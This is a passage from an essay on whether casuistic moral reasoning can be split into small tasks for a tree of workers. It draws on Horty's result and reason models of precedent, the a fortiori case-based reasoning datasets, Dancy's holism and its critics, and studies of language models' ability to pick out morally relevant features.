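Describing the case is harder than it looks because the cases in ethics books have already been shortened. Debbie's story filled one page, but a real ward would have supplied charts, nurses' notes and whatever her companion could add. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested this part of moral judgement separately. They had six language models and a group of people without philosophical training identify the morally relevant features of a situation, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Several hundred other people then compared the answers in pairs.

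On twelve scenarios from earlier research, every model did at least as well as the untrained people on all five tasks. Kilov and colleagues then wrote twelve new scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. On these, three of the six models did significantly worse than the untrained people at identifying the relevant features, though none did significantly worse at giving reasons or drawing conclusions. The models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may well do better, but few researchers have checked. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of models' moral competence and found only one that gave models raw information and had them pick out the relevant details.

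Even a good worker can fail when the context they need is spread through a long text. Ought (2020) had people judge claims about film reviews without reading the reviews. An expert supported each claim with subclaims and quotations, another expert added quotations against it, and each judge saw a single step of the argument. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the scheme classified 69% of 49 claims correctly, but only after the researchers had chosen the best way of pooling the judges' answers. Other ways gave accuracies as low as 55%.

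One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. Hints of their real age were spread throughout the review, so no short quotation could convey them. Debbie's "Let's get this over with" poses a similar problem, because its meaning depends on what she had been saying to everyone else that week. Longer arguments might help, as Ought suggests, but somebody would still have to notice that the context was missing.

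The second condition causes trouble from the first task onwards. Paulo points out that one needs some idea of what is morally relevant before one can describe a case as a moral problem. The description guides the search for paradigms, but a paradigm often shows which facts the description should have included. Someone describing the visit to the hospital might leave out whether the news could wait, and only realise that it matters after reading about the passer-by. The workers can deal with this by returning to the description and improving it after they look for paradigms. HCH allows such follow-up questions, so the dependence slows the work but doesn't make it impossible.

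Dependence between features is a more serious problem. When TRUTH-TELLER rated fairness as stronger for Victor than for Terry, it had to consider a second fact, the relationship between the people involved. A worker who saw only the word "fairness" could not have done that, and on the particularists' view a second fact may even change which side a feature favours. Whether a difference matters can also depend on another difference. For example, the visitor has a much better excuse in the fact that the news can wait if she means to tell her friend next week. Kilov and colleagues did not measure how far the skills they tested work independently, and they acknowledge that a model's answers to the early questions affected the information it had for later ones.

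As for the third condition, two careful people could accept all 40 answers about the visitor and still disagree. One might think it matters most that "he's fine" is false, like the seller's statement about the car, while the other might worry more that the truth could hurt the friend now, as it could have hurt the injured driver. Ought avoided such disagreements with a fixed rule of accepting a claim only if every step in its argument passed. That rule suits a chain of deductions, but a new case differs from every paradigm in some respect, so a casuist who rejected a comparison at the first difference would reject them all. Casuistry needs a rule that allows some differences, or a worker who reads all the answers and weighs them together.

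## When can the separate answers be combined by rule?

Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have developed rules that tolerate some differences between cases. Their work goes back to HYPO, a program that Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built in the 1980s to argue about trade secrets. Bench-Capon, in *HYPO'S Legacy*, treats the program as the start of a line of research.

CATO, the successor to HYPO, was built to teach law students to argue from cases. It describes each dispute as a set of factors, each of which always favours the same side. In a typical dispute, a company complains that a rival has misused its secret. It helps the company if the rival bribed an employee, and it helps the rival if the company had already told outsiders the secret. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) describes how the argument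 then proceeds. One side cites an earlier case that came out the way it wants and shares some helpful factors with the new one. The other side responds by distinguishing the earlier case from the new one.

Lawyers can argue like this about nearly any two cases, since few pairs have exactly the same factors, but their arguments don't settle when a court has to follow the earlier verdict. John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, has proposed two answers, the result model and the reason model, which apply to moral cases as easily as to trade secret cases.

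### A doctor who hears a threat

Suppose a patient tells his doctor that he means to attack someone, and she is deciding whether to break his confidence and warn that person. Five features might matter:

| Factor | Meaning | Side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| t | The patient is threatening an identifiable person | Disclosure |
| w | He has repeated the threat | Disclosure |
| v | The person is a child | Disclosure |
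| s | He asked the doctor to keep it secret | Silence |
| h | Disclosure would end his treatment | Silence |

Suppose also that everybody agrees a doctor was right to disclose in one earlier case, where the patient had repeatedly threatened a particular adult and had asked for secrecy. The set of factors in that case is {t, w, s}.

The result model consists of the a fortiori constraint, the rule that a case at least as strong for a verdict as a settled case must receive that verdict. A new case is at least as strong if it has every factor that favoured the verdict in the settled case and no factor against the verdict that the settled case lacked. Let F and A be the settled case's factors for and against its verdict, and let F′ and A′ be the new case's factors for and against the same verdict. The new case must receive that verdict whenever F ⊆ F′ and A′ ⊆ A, where ⊆ means "is contained in".

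In the earlier doctor's case, F is {t, w} and A is {s}. If a new patient has repeatedly threatened a child and asked for secrecy, his case is {t, w, v, s}. It contains both t and w, and the only factor against disclosure is s, so the doctor must disclose. The child's age is a difference between the cases, but it only strengthens the argument for disclosure.

If the patient has threatened an adult and disclosure would end his treatment, the case is {t, w, s, h}. The earlier verdict doesn't show whether t and w together outweigh h, so this case is open, meaning the doctor can decide either way without contradicting that verdict. The case is also open if the patient has made his threat only once, {t, s}, since the earlier doctor may have been right only because her patient kept repeating the threat.

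In the reason model, whoever decides a case also records a reason, a set of factors that was enough to justify the verdict. The decision ranks that reason above all the opposing factors in the case. If the earlier doctor's recorded reason was t alone, she ranked t above s, and the repetition made no difference. A later doctor who faces {t, s} could only justify silence by s, which would rank s above t and contradict the earlier decision, so she must disclose. If the earlier doctor had recorded t and w together as her reason, her decision would leave the later doctor free to decide either way.

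The case {t, w, s, h} is open in the reason model too, but to justify keeping quiet, the doctor has to cite h, either alone or with s, because h distinguishes her patient from the earlier one. If she cites s alone, she again contradicts the earlier ranking.

Horty's general requirement is consistency. A collection of settled cases, which he calls a case base, is inconsistent if its decisions rank the same two reasons in opposite orders. A new decision is permissible if adding it leaves the case base consistent, and a verdict is required if the opposite verdict would make the case base inconsistent. Liu and colleagues treat the result model as the special case in which the recorded reason includes every factor that favoured the verdict.

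| New case | Result model | Reason model, if the recorded reason was t |
|---|---|---|
| {t, w, v, s} | Disclose | Disclose |
| {t, w, s, h} | Open | Open |
| {t, s} | Open | Disclose |
| {t, v, s} | Open | Disclose |

The reason model decides more cases than the result model, but only if somebody knows the reason for the earlier decision. Judges publish their reasons, but a paradigm case in casuistry, such as Debbie's, may have an agreed verdict and no agreed reason. A recorded reason only picks out some facts that were enough for the verdict in one case. That is much less than a moral theory, so people with different theories might still agree on it. Where they don't, a casuist can safely use only the result model.

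### What the workers are spared

Neither model requires anybody to weigh one factor against another in the new case. Prakken (2021), in *A formal analysis of some factor- and precedent-based accounts of precedential constraint*, gives simple criteria for checking whether a settled case forces a verdict, based on the relevant differences between the two cases. A difference matters exactly when it makes the new case weaker for the verdict, so nobody needs to judge separately whether it matters. Once workers have listed the shared features and the differences, and said which side each feature favours, a short program can combine their answers without anyone rereading the stories.

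The checks also stay manageable when there are many settled cases. A direct test of consistency would compare every possible reason for one side with every possible reason for the other, and with 20 factors there are more than a million pairs. Canavotto proves in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* that checking the reasons and facts of the cases already decided is enough. With 100 settled cases, this takes at most 200 comparisons. Each comparison involves only the new case and one settled case, so a tree of workers could easily divide them up.

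However, the rule can give badly wrong answers if a factor is missing from the list. In the hospital example, workers checked five settled cases for eight features. In one, a neighbour misleads a murderer about where his next victim lives. Suppose the murderer had asked the neighbour outright. Three of the eight features would count against the neighbour's lie: it is false, the listener asked, and the listener has a decision that depends on the answer. Little or nothing would count in its favour, because the checklist has no entry for saving a life. The visitor's lie about the dog has only two of those three features against it, and it would spare her friend a dangerous shock. Under the a fortiori constraint, she may therefore say "he's fine" because the neighbour may lie, even though his lie is justified by preventing a murder.

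The scheme would have reached this verdict even if every worker had answered every question correctly. Adding a ninth question, whether the lie protects somebody's life, removes the mistake. But then, under the result model, none of the five settled cases forces a verdict in the visitor's case, because each has some support for its own verdict that her case lacks. For example, the patient with the tumour had a treatment to choose, and the wife with the surprise party would be glad afterwards that her husband had misled her.

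### How many cases a settled case decides

In the doctor's example, every patient threatens an identifiable person, and each of the other four factors can be present or absent, so there are 16 possible cases. Under the result model, the case {t, w, s} decides four of them, including itself. Under the reason model, it decides eight if the recorded reason was t, and the eight cases in which disclosure would end the treatment remain undecided.

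An easier case would decide fewer cases. Hardly anyone would object to disclosure if the patient had repeatedly threatened a child, hadn't asked for secrecy and would stay in treatment anyway. But {t, w, v} is the strongest possible case for disclosure, so under the result model it decides no case but itself. If people agreed instead that the doctor should disclose in {t, s, h}, where the patient has threatened an adult once, asked for secrecy and would leave treatment, that one verdict would decide all 16 cases. This is a problem for a casuist who wants to use the rule. Casuists start from paradigm cases because almost nobody disputes them, but the a fortiori constraint decides the most cases when it starts from one near the borderline, where people do disagree.

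Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, call a case a landmark if no other case in the collection forces its verdict. They tried the result model on several datasets, treating each record as a settled case and its outcome as the verdict. Many of the features were quantities, such as age, so they used a statistical method to work out which end of each scale favours which outcome. They then counted the landmarks and measured consistency, the share of records on which no other record forces the opposite outcome. Subtracting the landmarks from the total gives the share of records whose actual outcome some other record forces:

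| Data | Records | Another record forces the actual outcome | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers leaving a fictional telephone company | 7,010 | 14% | 95.6% |
| University admissions | 500 | 82% | 91.2% |
| Hypothetical mushrooms | 8,124 | 99.7% | 100% |
| Reoffending within two years | 5,873 | 98.5% | 8.1% |
| Risk of reoffending, labelled by a simple rule | 907 | 99.3% | 100% |
| Duty to pay damages in Dutch law | 1,024 | 98.2% | 98.6% |
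| A fictional welfare benefit | 99,988 | 99.5% | 48.5% |

The rule is useful only where both percentages are high. The telephone company's records are almost perfectly consistent, but mainly because they seldom bear on one another. When van Woerkom and colleagues used a different statistical method to order the features, the share of customers whose outcome was forced by another record rose to 82%, but consistency fell to 59.2%. Neither method made the model both widely applicable and consistent on these data.

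The reoffending records come from COMPAS, a dataset of people whom American courts had assessed for risk of reoffending. Two of the records cause much of the inconsistency. One is a 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences, charged with a minor crime, who reoffended. Most of the others were younger or had worse records, so by the a fortiori constraint her case forces the outcome "reoffends" on 4,969 of the 5,873 records. The other is a 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences who did not reoffend, and his case forces the opposite outcome on 4,036.

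Van Woerkom and colleagues point out that reoffending is a behaviour and sets no precedent for others to follow. They therefore simplified the data to age and earlier offences, and replaced the outcomes with the verdicts of a short risk-assessment rule. The result was fully consistent, and six landmarks forced all the other verdicts. So the model may still work on people's judgments, despite the 8.1%. But that figure does show how far the effect of one odd record can spread. If casuists wrongly accepted a single borderline verdict, the rule could repeat the mistake in thousands of cases, and no worker would be in a position to notice.

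The welfare data do poorly because a few features don't always favor the same side. A longer distance to the hospital, for example, counts for a claim if the patient is an out-patient and against it otherwise. After van Woerkom and colleagues removed three such features and adjusted the outcomes to match, consistency rose to 100%. They then added cases until the cases forced a verdict on every possible claim, and 19 landmarks were enough to decide them all. A small set of settled cases can therefore decide a large number of claims if each factor always favors the same side.

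None of these datasets contains moral verdicts, or even the decisions of real judges. The Dutch tort data, for example, consist of all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no features, with verdicts derived from a formal version of the law. High scores on data like these show that the model can recover verdicts that already follow a suitable rule, but particularists deny that moral verdicts follow such a rule. The Dutch national police have used the model in a system that helps people identify fraudulent web shops, though a person stays involved in the decisions.

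### Features that come in degrees

Adding settled cases doesn't always close the gaps. Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that if two features have no upper limit, a finite collection may be unable to decide every case. Suppose that youth and earlier offences both point to a high risk of reoffending. However many cases the collection contains, somebody could be a year older than anyone with a high-risk verdict and have one more earlier offence than anyone with a low-risk verdict. The high-risk cases can't decide his case because he is older than everyone in them, and the low-risk cases can't because he has more offences than everyone in them. An upper limit on age solves the problem in this example, since nobody can then be older than the oldest person in the collection.

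Degrees also cause trouble for the reason model. In *Modifying the reason model* (2020), Horty recalls finding that the reason model collapsed into the result model when he allowed features with many values, and he proposes a modification to keep them apart. An example shows roughly why they collapse. A doctor discloses when an attack seems 60% likely, and gives as her reason that the likelihood is above 30%. A second doctor thinks an attack is 40% likely, so the earlier reason applies to her case. But she can cite as a factor for silence that the likelihood is no higher than 40%, which was not true in the first case. Any difference of degree that weakens the case for disclosure lets her distinguish the earlier case in a similar way. Such differences are common in moral cases, where threats can be more or less credible and treatment more or less likely to help.

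### Grouping factors under broader ones

The result model doesn't settle {t, v, s}, a single threat against a child. Disclosure was right when the patient had repeated his threat to an adult, but this patient hasn't repeated his, and under the model the child's age can't make up for that. Many people would say that the grave danger in both cases is what counts. Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, extend the reason model to allow for this reasoning. In their version, a decision about the basic factors can support an intermediate factor, and decisions about intermediate factors also bind later decision-makers.

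They illustrate it with Jack and Jo, who are deciding whether their children may have ice cream. Emma folded her clothes but threw her toys on the floor. She handed in her homework but didn't pay attention in class. Jo decides that Emma tidied her room and so behaved at home, but misbehaved at school. Jo gives her the ice cream because good behaviour at home counts for more. Max, who made his bed but interrupted his teacher, then asks Jack for ice cream. If the parents consider only the basic factors, Emma's case doesn't bind Jack, because making a bed isn't the same as folding clothes. But both children behaved at home and misbehaved at school, so Jack must say yes if the parents also consider these intermediate decisions.

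The same method would also decide {t, v, s}. If repetition and the victim's age each support the intermediate factor "the danger is grave", and the earlier doctor disclosed because the danger was grave, then the doctor whose patient threatened a child must disclose too.

Grouping can also free somebody from an earlier decision. Canavotto and Horty give an abstract example, retold here with the same family. Suppose Emma folded her clothes, handed in her homework and was inattentive, and Jo decided that the homework made up for the inattention. If the parents ignore the intermediate steps, they will remember only that folding clothes outweighed being inattentive. Max, who has folded his clothes and been inattentive but hasn't handed in any homework, must then get his ice cream. If they keep the intermediate steps, Jack can refuse, because Max, unlike Emma, hasn't behaved at school.

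This version suits amplification well because one worker can judge Max's behaviour at home and another his behaviour at school, and neither needs to see the whole case. But details are lost when specific facts are grouped into broader categories. Jack may think that interrupting a teacher is much worse than daydreaming, but once both count as misbehaving at school, he can't use the difference to refuse Max.

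Bench-Capon objects that intermediate factors aren't part of the law. He argues that the people who build computer models invent them to describe how judges reason, and that judges need not acknowledge them. Canavotto and Horty answer that he may be right about the legal fields he has in mind, but they want to understand normative reasoning in general. The objection seems weaker in ethics, where people do use broad notions such as grave danger. But somebody still has to decide which facts make a danger grave, and people who agree about both of the doctors' cases may disagree about that.

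### When settled cases force opposite verdicts

Horty's original models assume that the settled cases are consistent. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, give an example in which they aren't. In one trade-secret case, the company had taken security measures but had told outsiders the secret, and a buyer could have worked out how the product was made. The company won. In another, the company had taken the same measures, a buyer could again have worked out the secret, and the rival had obtained it by deception. That company lost, although its case was stronger. A new case has all four factors. It is at least as strong for the company as the first case, which the company won, and at least as strong for the rival as the second, which the rival won, so the a fortiori constraint forces both verdicts.

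According to Di Florio and colleagues, the facts alone cannot settle such a conflict, so they also consider which court made each decision and when. They set aside decisions by courts with no authority over the present one and decisions that have since been overruled. If the remaining decisions still conflict, the more recent decision of the higher court prevails. Their earlier paper, *When Precedents Clash* (2024), also excludes decisions made in ignorance of a binding precedent.

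That last exclusion would make sense in ethics, since a verdict deserves less trust if the people who reached it overlooked a similar settled case. But casuistry has no supreme court whose verdicts outrank the others. The early casuists did give weight to the authors who held an opinion, but a modern casuist who settled conflicts by rank would have to explain why higher-ranked authors were more likely to be right. Preferring the later verdict would also require some reason to think that moral opinion had improved since the earlier one.

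Canavotto's solution doesn't depend on courts. She lets existing conflicts stand and requires only that a new decision add no more. She proves that at least one decision is then always permissible, and that nobody ever has to decide a case both ways.

Suppose that a second doctor kept quiet in {t, s, h} and recorded s as her reason. She ranked s above t, whereas the first doctor ranked t above s. If a third doctor faces {t, s}, either verdict only repeats a ranking that an earlier doctor made, so Canavotto's rule permits both. The third doctor isn't under contradictory obligations, but the rule gives her no guidance.

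A casuist would probably look again at the second doctor's reason. The two verdicts don't conflict under the result model, because the second patient had threatened his victim only once and would have left treatment. If h really justified the second doctor's silence, the conflict disappears, and the third doctor must disclose. But to decide which reason the second doctor should have given, the casuist has to judge how much the threat, the secrecy and the treatment each mattered in her case, and comparing sets of factors can't settle that.

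## What if a feature counts differently in another case?

Horty's rules for combining the workers' answers assume that a factor favours the same side in every case. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022), which restates his models in logic, builds in this assumption by sorting the factors into two separate sets, one for each side. If holism is right, a moral feature needn't favour the same side in every case.

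### Dancy's argument for holism

Dancy first argued for holism by collecting examples. Berker's teaching handout, *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons*, lists several besides the stolen library book. The pleasure an act gives is usually a reason to do it, but Dancy thinks the fun Little Joe gets from squashing worms is a reason against squashing them. Pain is usually a reason against an act, but if every right action pains Satan, his pain is no reason to stop acting rightly. A promise usually gives a reason to keep it, but not if it was made under duress. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Dancy adds that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that this doesn't make the act any better.

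Some of these examples are easy to dispute, though the one about the promise is harder. A utilitarian who values all pleasure can say that Joe's fun does count slightly in favour of squashing the worms, and that people deny this because they dislike what his fun reveals about him.

Since about 2000, Dancy has relied more on a comparison with other kinds of reason. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Similarly, a metaphor that improves one poem can spoil another. Dancy finds it incredible that moral reasons have a different logic from all the rest. Berker doubts that everyone accepts the starting point, since some philosophers would say that the red appearance still supports "it is red" and that knowing about the drug outweighs it. Even if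 the comparison succeeds, it doesn't show how often a moral reason for an action in one case counts against it in another.

Dancy explains the changes by giving facts different roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates most of them with somebody deciding whether to make a funny remark:

| Role | What the fact does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Counts for or against the act | The remark is funny |
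| Enabler | Allows another fact to count as a reason | The listeners will appreciate it |
| Disabler | Stops another fact from counting as a reason | It would offend somebody |
| Intensifier | Makes another reason stronger | The mood is too gloomy |
| Attenuator | Makes another reason weaker | Somebody made a similar joke a minute ago |

A disabled reason stops counting altogether, rather than being outweighed, as with the stolen book. Berker adds "flippers", facts that turn a reason for an act into a reason against it, as the drug does with the red appearance.

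### Where the forced verdict fails

In the confidentiality example, a doctor rightly disclosed her patient's threat in the case {t, w, s}, where he had threatened an identifiable person (t), repeated the threat (w) and asked for secrecy (s). The a fortiori constraint extends her verdict to other cases by assuming that adding a factor in favour of disclosure, or removing one against it, never weakens the argument for disclosure.

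Suppose another patient has told his doctor at every appointment for ten years that he is going to break his brother's neck, and has asked her to keep this to herself. He has never hurt his brother, and the two go fishing together most weekends. His case is also {t, w, s} on the checklist, so the constraint requires her to disclose. But in the earlier case the repetition showed that the patient meant what he said, and here it shows that he says it habitually. His doctor would have more cause to worry if he had said it for the first time today. For this patient, adding w weakens the case for disclosure, and the earlier verdict doesn't give the doctor a good reason to break his confidence.

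A factor on the other side can change in the same way. Suppose people agree that a doctor was right to keep quiet in {t, s, h}, where the patient made a single threat, asked for secrecy and would have left treatment. A later case has the same three factors, but this patient wants secrecy so that his intended victim won't be on guard. The constraint still forces the doctor to keep quiet, although the request is now one of the best reasons to warn somebody.

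The doctor treating the man with the brother could avoid the mistake by adding a factor r, "he has made the same threat for years without any violence", on the side of silence. The case becomes {t, w, s, r}, which the earlier verdict does not decide. Dancy would call r a disabler, or perhaps a flipper, rather than a reason for silence, but the constraint requires only that r never strengthens the case for disclosure. Workers could also record an enabler or intensifier on the same side as the reason it helps, and a disabler or attenuator on the opposite side. The constraint is therefore compatible with a good deal of holism, since a factor may matter greatly in one case and not at all in another, as long as it never changes sides.

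However, a worker who reads that a promise was free of duress, and is asked which side this favours, will probably answer "neither", because the absence of threats is not itself a reason to do anything. The fact would then drop out of the comparison. A better question is whether the case for keeping the promise would be weaker without that fact. Even this question has no fixed answer when a fact disables reasons on both sides. For example, if the patient was delirious with fever when he spoke, his threat and his request for secrecy both count for less. The fever favours silence if the threat matters more in the case than the request, and disclosure if the request matters more.

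If workers had to allow for every possible change of side, the number of questions would grow very quickly. Ten yes-or-no features with fixed sides need ten judgements. If the side of each may depend on the other nine, each needs a judgement for all 2⁹ = 512 combinations of those nine, which makes 5,120 judgements in total. At a minute each, that is about 85 hours instead of ten minutes. Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, notes that n such factors give 2ⁿ possible situations, which for ten factors is 1,024. Deciding every possible case outright would therefore take only a fifth as many judgements, and nobody would need to compare cases. The scheme could save work by covering only combinations that come up, but each worker would then have to read the whole case.

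### The additive fallacy

Workers test whether a difference matters by changing a paradigm in that one respect, but this test can mislead them. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) describes the best-known argument of this kind, from James Rachels's work on euthanasia. One man drowns his young cousin. Another sets out to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning, and stands by until he is dead. The second man seems no better than the first. Rachels concluded that the bare difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally here, so it can't matter when comparing a doctor who kills a dying patient with one who lets her die.

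Kagan calls this a contrast argument and thinks it commits the additive fallacy, because it relies on each feature adding a fixed amount to a total. Killing rather than letting die might make no moral difference when two men both want their cousins dead, but a large one when two doctors both want to help.

The earlier test of the tumour case can lead to the same fallacy. The doctor's lie still seemed wrong when the patient had no treatment to choose, so a worker may conclude that having no decision to make is irrelevant. But perhaps the lie still seemed wrong because the doctor's professional duty is enough to make it wrong. The visitor has no such duty, so in her case the lack of a decision could make an evasive answer acceptable. A worker who sees only the altered tumour case can't rule this out.

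Giving the worker one feature with no case around it doesn't help. Dancy compares this to measuring a footballer's contribution to today's win by asking how the match would have gone with no other players on the field.

Keeling gives an example, taken from Horty, in which no system of fixed weights works. Heat is a reason not to go for a run, and so is rain, but together they may be a weaker reason than either alone, because rain makes the heat more bearable. Suppose you should run if it is both hot and raining or if it is neither, but not otherwise. Each factor scores 1 if present and −1 if absent, heat has weight a and rain has weight b, and the rule is to run if the weighted total is at least 0. The total must be below 0 on a hot, dry day, so a − b < 0, and on a cool, wet day, so −a + b < 0. Adding these two inequalities gives 0 < 0, which is impossible.

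The a fortiori constraint uses no weights, but it also gives the wrong answer here. If it was right to stay at home on a hot, dry day, and rain also favours staying at home, the constraint requires staying at home on a hot, wet day.

Brown thinks the problem comes from adding naively. Kant held that happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. No single score for happiness can express this. But Brown shows that if the parts of a situation don't overlap, one can nearly always find values for them that add up to the right totals. Here, happiness would have one value for the virtuous and another for the vicious. Adding this way doesn't save much work, though, because someone must know how happiness and virtue combine before assigning the values.

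### Describing the features more finely

Many of Dancy's opponents say that he has stated only part of each reason. On their view, my full reason for returning the book to you is that I borrowed it from you and you rightfully own it. That isn't true of the library's book, so the example doesn't show the same reason counting differently. Likewise, my full reason for keeping a promise is that I made it freely. Hooker, one of Dancy's critics, thinks the distinction between reasons, enablers and the rest is unnecessary.

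Dancy replies that the description has no obvious stopping point, since the promise must be free of duress, must not be a promise to do something immoral, and so on. He also says that the completed description only guarantees that there is a reason somewhere inside it. The absence of duress still doesn't count in favour of anything.

Workers comparing cases can ignore the point about guarantees. They need descriptions that always favour the same side, whether or not a philosopher would call them reasons. The length of the descriptions matters much more. Berker struggles to think of more than three or four enabling conditions, including conditions on conditions, for any of Dancy's examples. If that holds generally, the work is manageable. With ten features, workers could ask of each one whether any of the other nine can change which side it favours, which takes 90 questions. If each feature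 depends on at most four others, there are 16 combinations per feature to judge, or 160 in all. At about a minute each, the 250 judgments would take a little over four hours. Asking about features in pairs would, however, miss a change that needs two other facts at once.

But Dancy's examples are a few lines long, and most have a single twist. In *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), by Cullity and Holton, Cullity shows how a description can grow as it rules out exceptions. Suppose the reason to do something is that I would enjoy it non-sadistically. This doesn't exclude malice that falls short of sadism, enjoying the sight of harm without malice, or enjoying destruction that hurts nobody. The only short way to exclude all such cases seems to be to say that I would enjoy it innocuously. That description always counts on the same side, but a worker needs moral judgement to apply it. Similarly,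 "he has repeated the threat in a way that shows he means it" always favours disclosure, but nobody can tell whether it applies without knowing about the ten years of threats and the fishing trips.

Researchers who model legal reasoning have compromised by combining features that have to be judged together into one factor. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) acknowledges that factors may not be independent. For instance, a more serious suspected crime may justify a greater intrusion on privacy. For a dispute that depends on absence and income together, the paper suggests a single factor, "income sufficient given absence". Earlier decisions show which combinations of the two it applies to. One worker can then consider absence and income together, and everybody else can treat the result as an ordinary factor that always favours the same side. The distance to the hospital in the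 welfare data could similarly be split into one factor for in-patients and another for out-patients.

Finer description therefore makes it possible to divide the reasoning into small tasks again when a few plain facts settle which side a feature counts for and somebody knows which facts they are. When the description needs words such as "innocuously", someone must still make a judgement that depends on the whole case, but they make it when describing the cases rather than when comparing them. Even when the method works, each settled verdict decides fewer new cases, because fewer cases share a very specific feature.

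### Treating reasons as defaults

Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) treats a reason as a default, a rule that supports its conclusion unless something defeats it. A default can be defeated by a stronger opposing reason, or by a fact that undercuts it, removing it from consideration without necessarily supporting the opposite conclusion. For example, having taken a drug that makes blue things look red undercuts the default "it looks red, so it is red". A more specific default, "it looks red and I have taken the drug, so it is blue", then applies instead. Looking red now supports the conclusion that the object is blue, even though the rules have not changed.

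If a finite list of defaults and exceptions could cover every change in how a feature counts, holism would be true and particularism false. Defenders of moral principles often make this point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Dancy replies that the principles would then be "cosmic accidents". Someone designing a scheme for workers would still accept them if they were reliable.

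Default rules with exceptions are easy to divide into small tasks. The rule that a repeated threat supports disclosure could have the exception "unless the person has made it for years without any violence". That exception could have its own exception, "unless he has recently bought a weapon". Each exception is a short factual question that a separate worker could answer, and a program could apply the answers in order, so nobody would need to judge 512 combinations of features.

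Models of trade-secret law already let one factor cancel or override another. In *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022), a company that told outsiders its secret may cancel the damage to its case by showing that it restricted the disclosures. A "knockout" factor settles an issue regardless of the opposing factors. For example, a company that waived confidentiality loses that issue even if it had a formal non-disclosure agreement. But the court must still decide whether one factor is strong enough to cancel another.

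An incomplete list of exceptions gives wrong answers without any warning. If nobody has written down the exception about years of harmless threats, the default stands and the doctor discloses. A worker could be asked whether anything in the case makes repetition less worrying than usual, but would have to read the whole case to answer. Treating reasons as defaults restores the division into small tasks only if people have found the important exceptions in advance. If they have missed one, somebody who notices a wrong verdict can still add it without changing the other rules.

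### Accepting that only some reasons vary

Cullity defends a middle position, weak particularism about reasons, on which some reasons count differently in different cases and others always count the same way. Enjoyment is the first kind, but he thinks inflicting suffering on others for your own enjoyment always counts against an act. Even if saving the world required hurting an evil megalomaniac, it would be wrong to hurt him for fun.

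Cullity also offers a partial explanation. "I would enjoy it" leaves out what I would enjoy, which may be good or bad. Similarly, needing something, wanting to know something or relying on somebody may serve a bad purpose, and a promise or a law may have bad content. The reason not to lie normally comes from respect for what the other person is trying to do, so he sees no reason not to lie to a murderer at the door.

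This could help workers predict which features will support the opposite conclusion in another case. A request for secrecy is an obvious candidate, because the patient may want secrecy for a good or a bad purpose. A second worker could be told about the request and find out its purpose. Even if all ten features on a list needed one such follow-up question, there would be only 20 questions. But the method would miss the case of the man who threatens his brother. His repetition no longer mattered because it had stopped being evidence that he meant the threat, and that can happen without anyone having a bad purpose.

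Crisp's objection to Dancy in *Ethics without reasons?* (2007) covers this example better. He argues that the reasons in Dancy's examples are non-ultimate, meaning that they matter only because of something more basic. Some basic reasons seem never to vary. For example, the fact that an action causes suffering to an animal or other non-rational being seems always to count against it. On this approach, repetition matters because it shows that the brother is in danger, and danger to him always favours a warning.

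A scheme could use danger as an intermediate factor, of the kind used in Canavotto and Horty's version of the reason model. One worker would read the patient's history and estimate the danger, and another would compare the danger with that in settled cases. The first worker would still have to consider many facts together, but only to make a prediction, which a psychiatrist could do without taking a view on confidentiality. The moral comparison would then use only factors that always favor the same side.

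So weak holism can restore the division into small tasks, at least for the moral part of the work, if people can agree on a short list of basic reasons. That is a lot to ask of casuists, who hoped to manage without agreement at that level. Dancy would also dispute many of the entries. Some philosophers suggest that virtues supply the invariant reasons, so that being considerate always counts in an act's favour. Dancy replies that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that this is no reason to do it. Without an agreed list, workers who accept weak holism know only that some features are safe to judge separately, not which ones.

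### Staying close to a paradigm

A casuist could accept that any feature might count differently in another case, but reply that this rarely happens between similar cases. The philosophers Mark Lance and Margaret Little hold that generalisations such as "lying is wrong" are true under privileged conditions. These conditions may not hold when someone lies to a murderer at the door, or in a game whose players expect to deceive one another. Paradigm cases seem to meet such conditions, so a new case that differs from one of them only in a detail or two will probably still meet most of them.

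Suppose each difference between two cases has a 2% chance, independently of the others, of making some feature count for the opposite side. With three differences, no feature switches sides about 94% of the time. With 30, that falls to about 55%. Comparing only very similar cases would therefore prevent many mistakes, but it would not restore the division into small tasks, because the workers still couldn't tell which of their comparisons had gone wrong.

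The 2% is also invented, and it isn't clear where a real figure would come from. In *Particularism and Default Reasons* (2004), Vayrynen argues that calling a reason normal or default doesn't tell us how often it holds, because that depends on how the world happens to be, which we shouldn't claim to settle with a theory of reasons. Particularists need some distinction between default reasons and others, because they allow that almost anything could be a reason in a suitable context, which seems to put pain on the same level as the colour of a shoelace. In *Turning on Default Reasons* (2007), McKeever and Ridge argue that all but the most modest versions of this distinction are either implausible or too weak to help.

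Researchers could estimate the rate by giving people pairs of cases that differ in one respect and recording how often a feature counts for a conclusion in one case and against it in the other. But the rate in ordinary cases might be far lower than in the hard cases that casuists most want to decide, since hard cases tend to have unusual circumstances, where enablers are most likely to be missing.

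It is also hard to know which cases are close. The man who has threatened his brother for ten years matches the patient in the settled case on every factor in the checklist, so the two cases are no distance apart by that measure. Anyone who thinks they are far apart is relying on facts about the brothers that the checklist leaves out.

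## Can similarity be judged one respect at a time?

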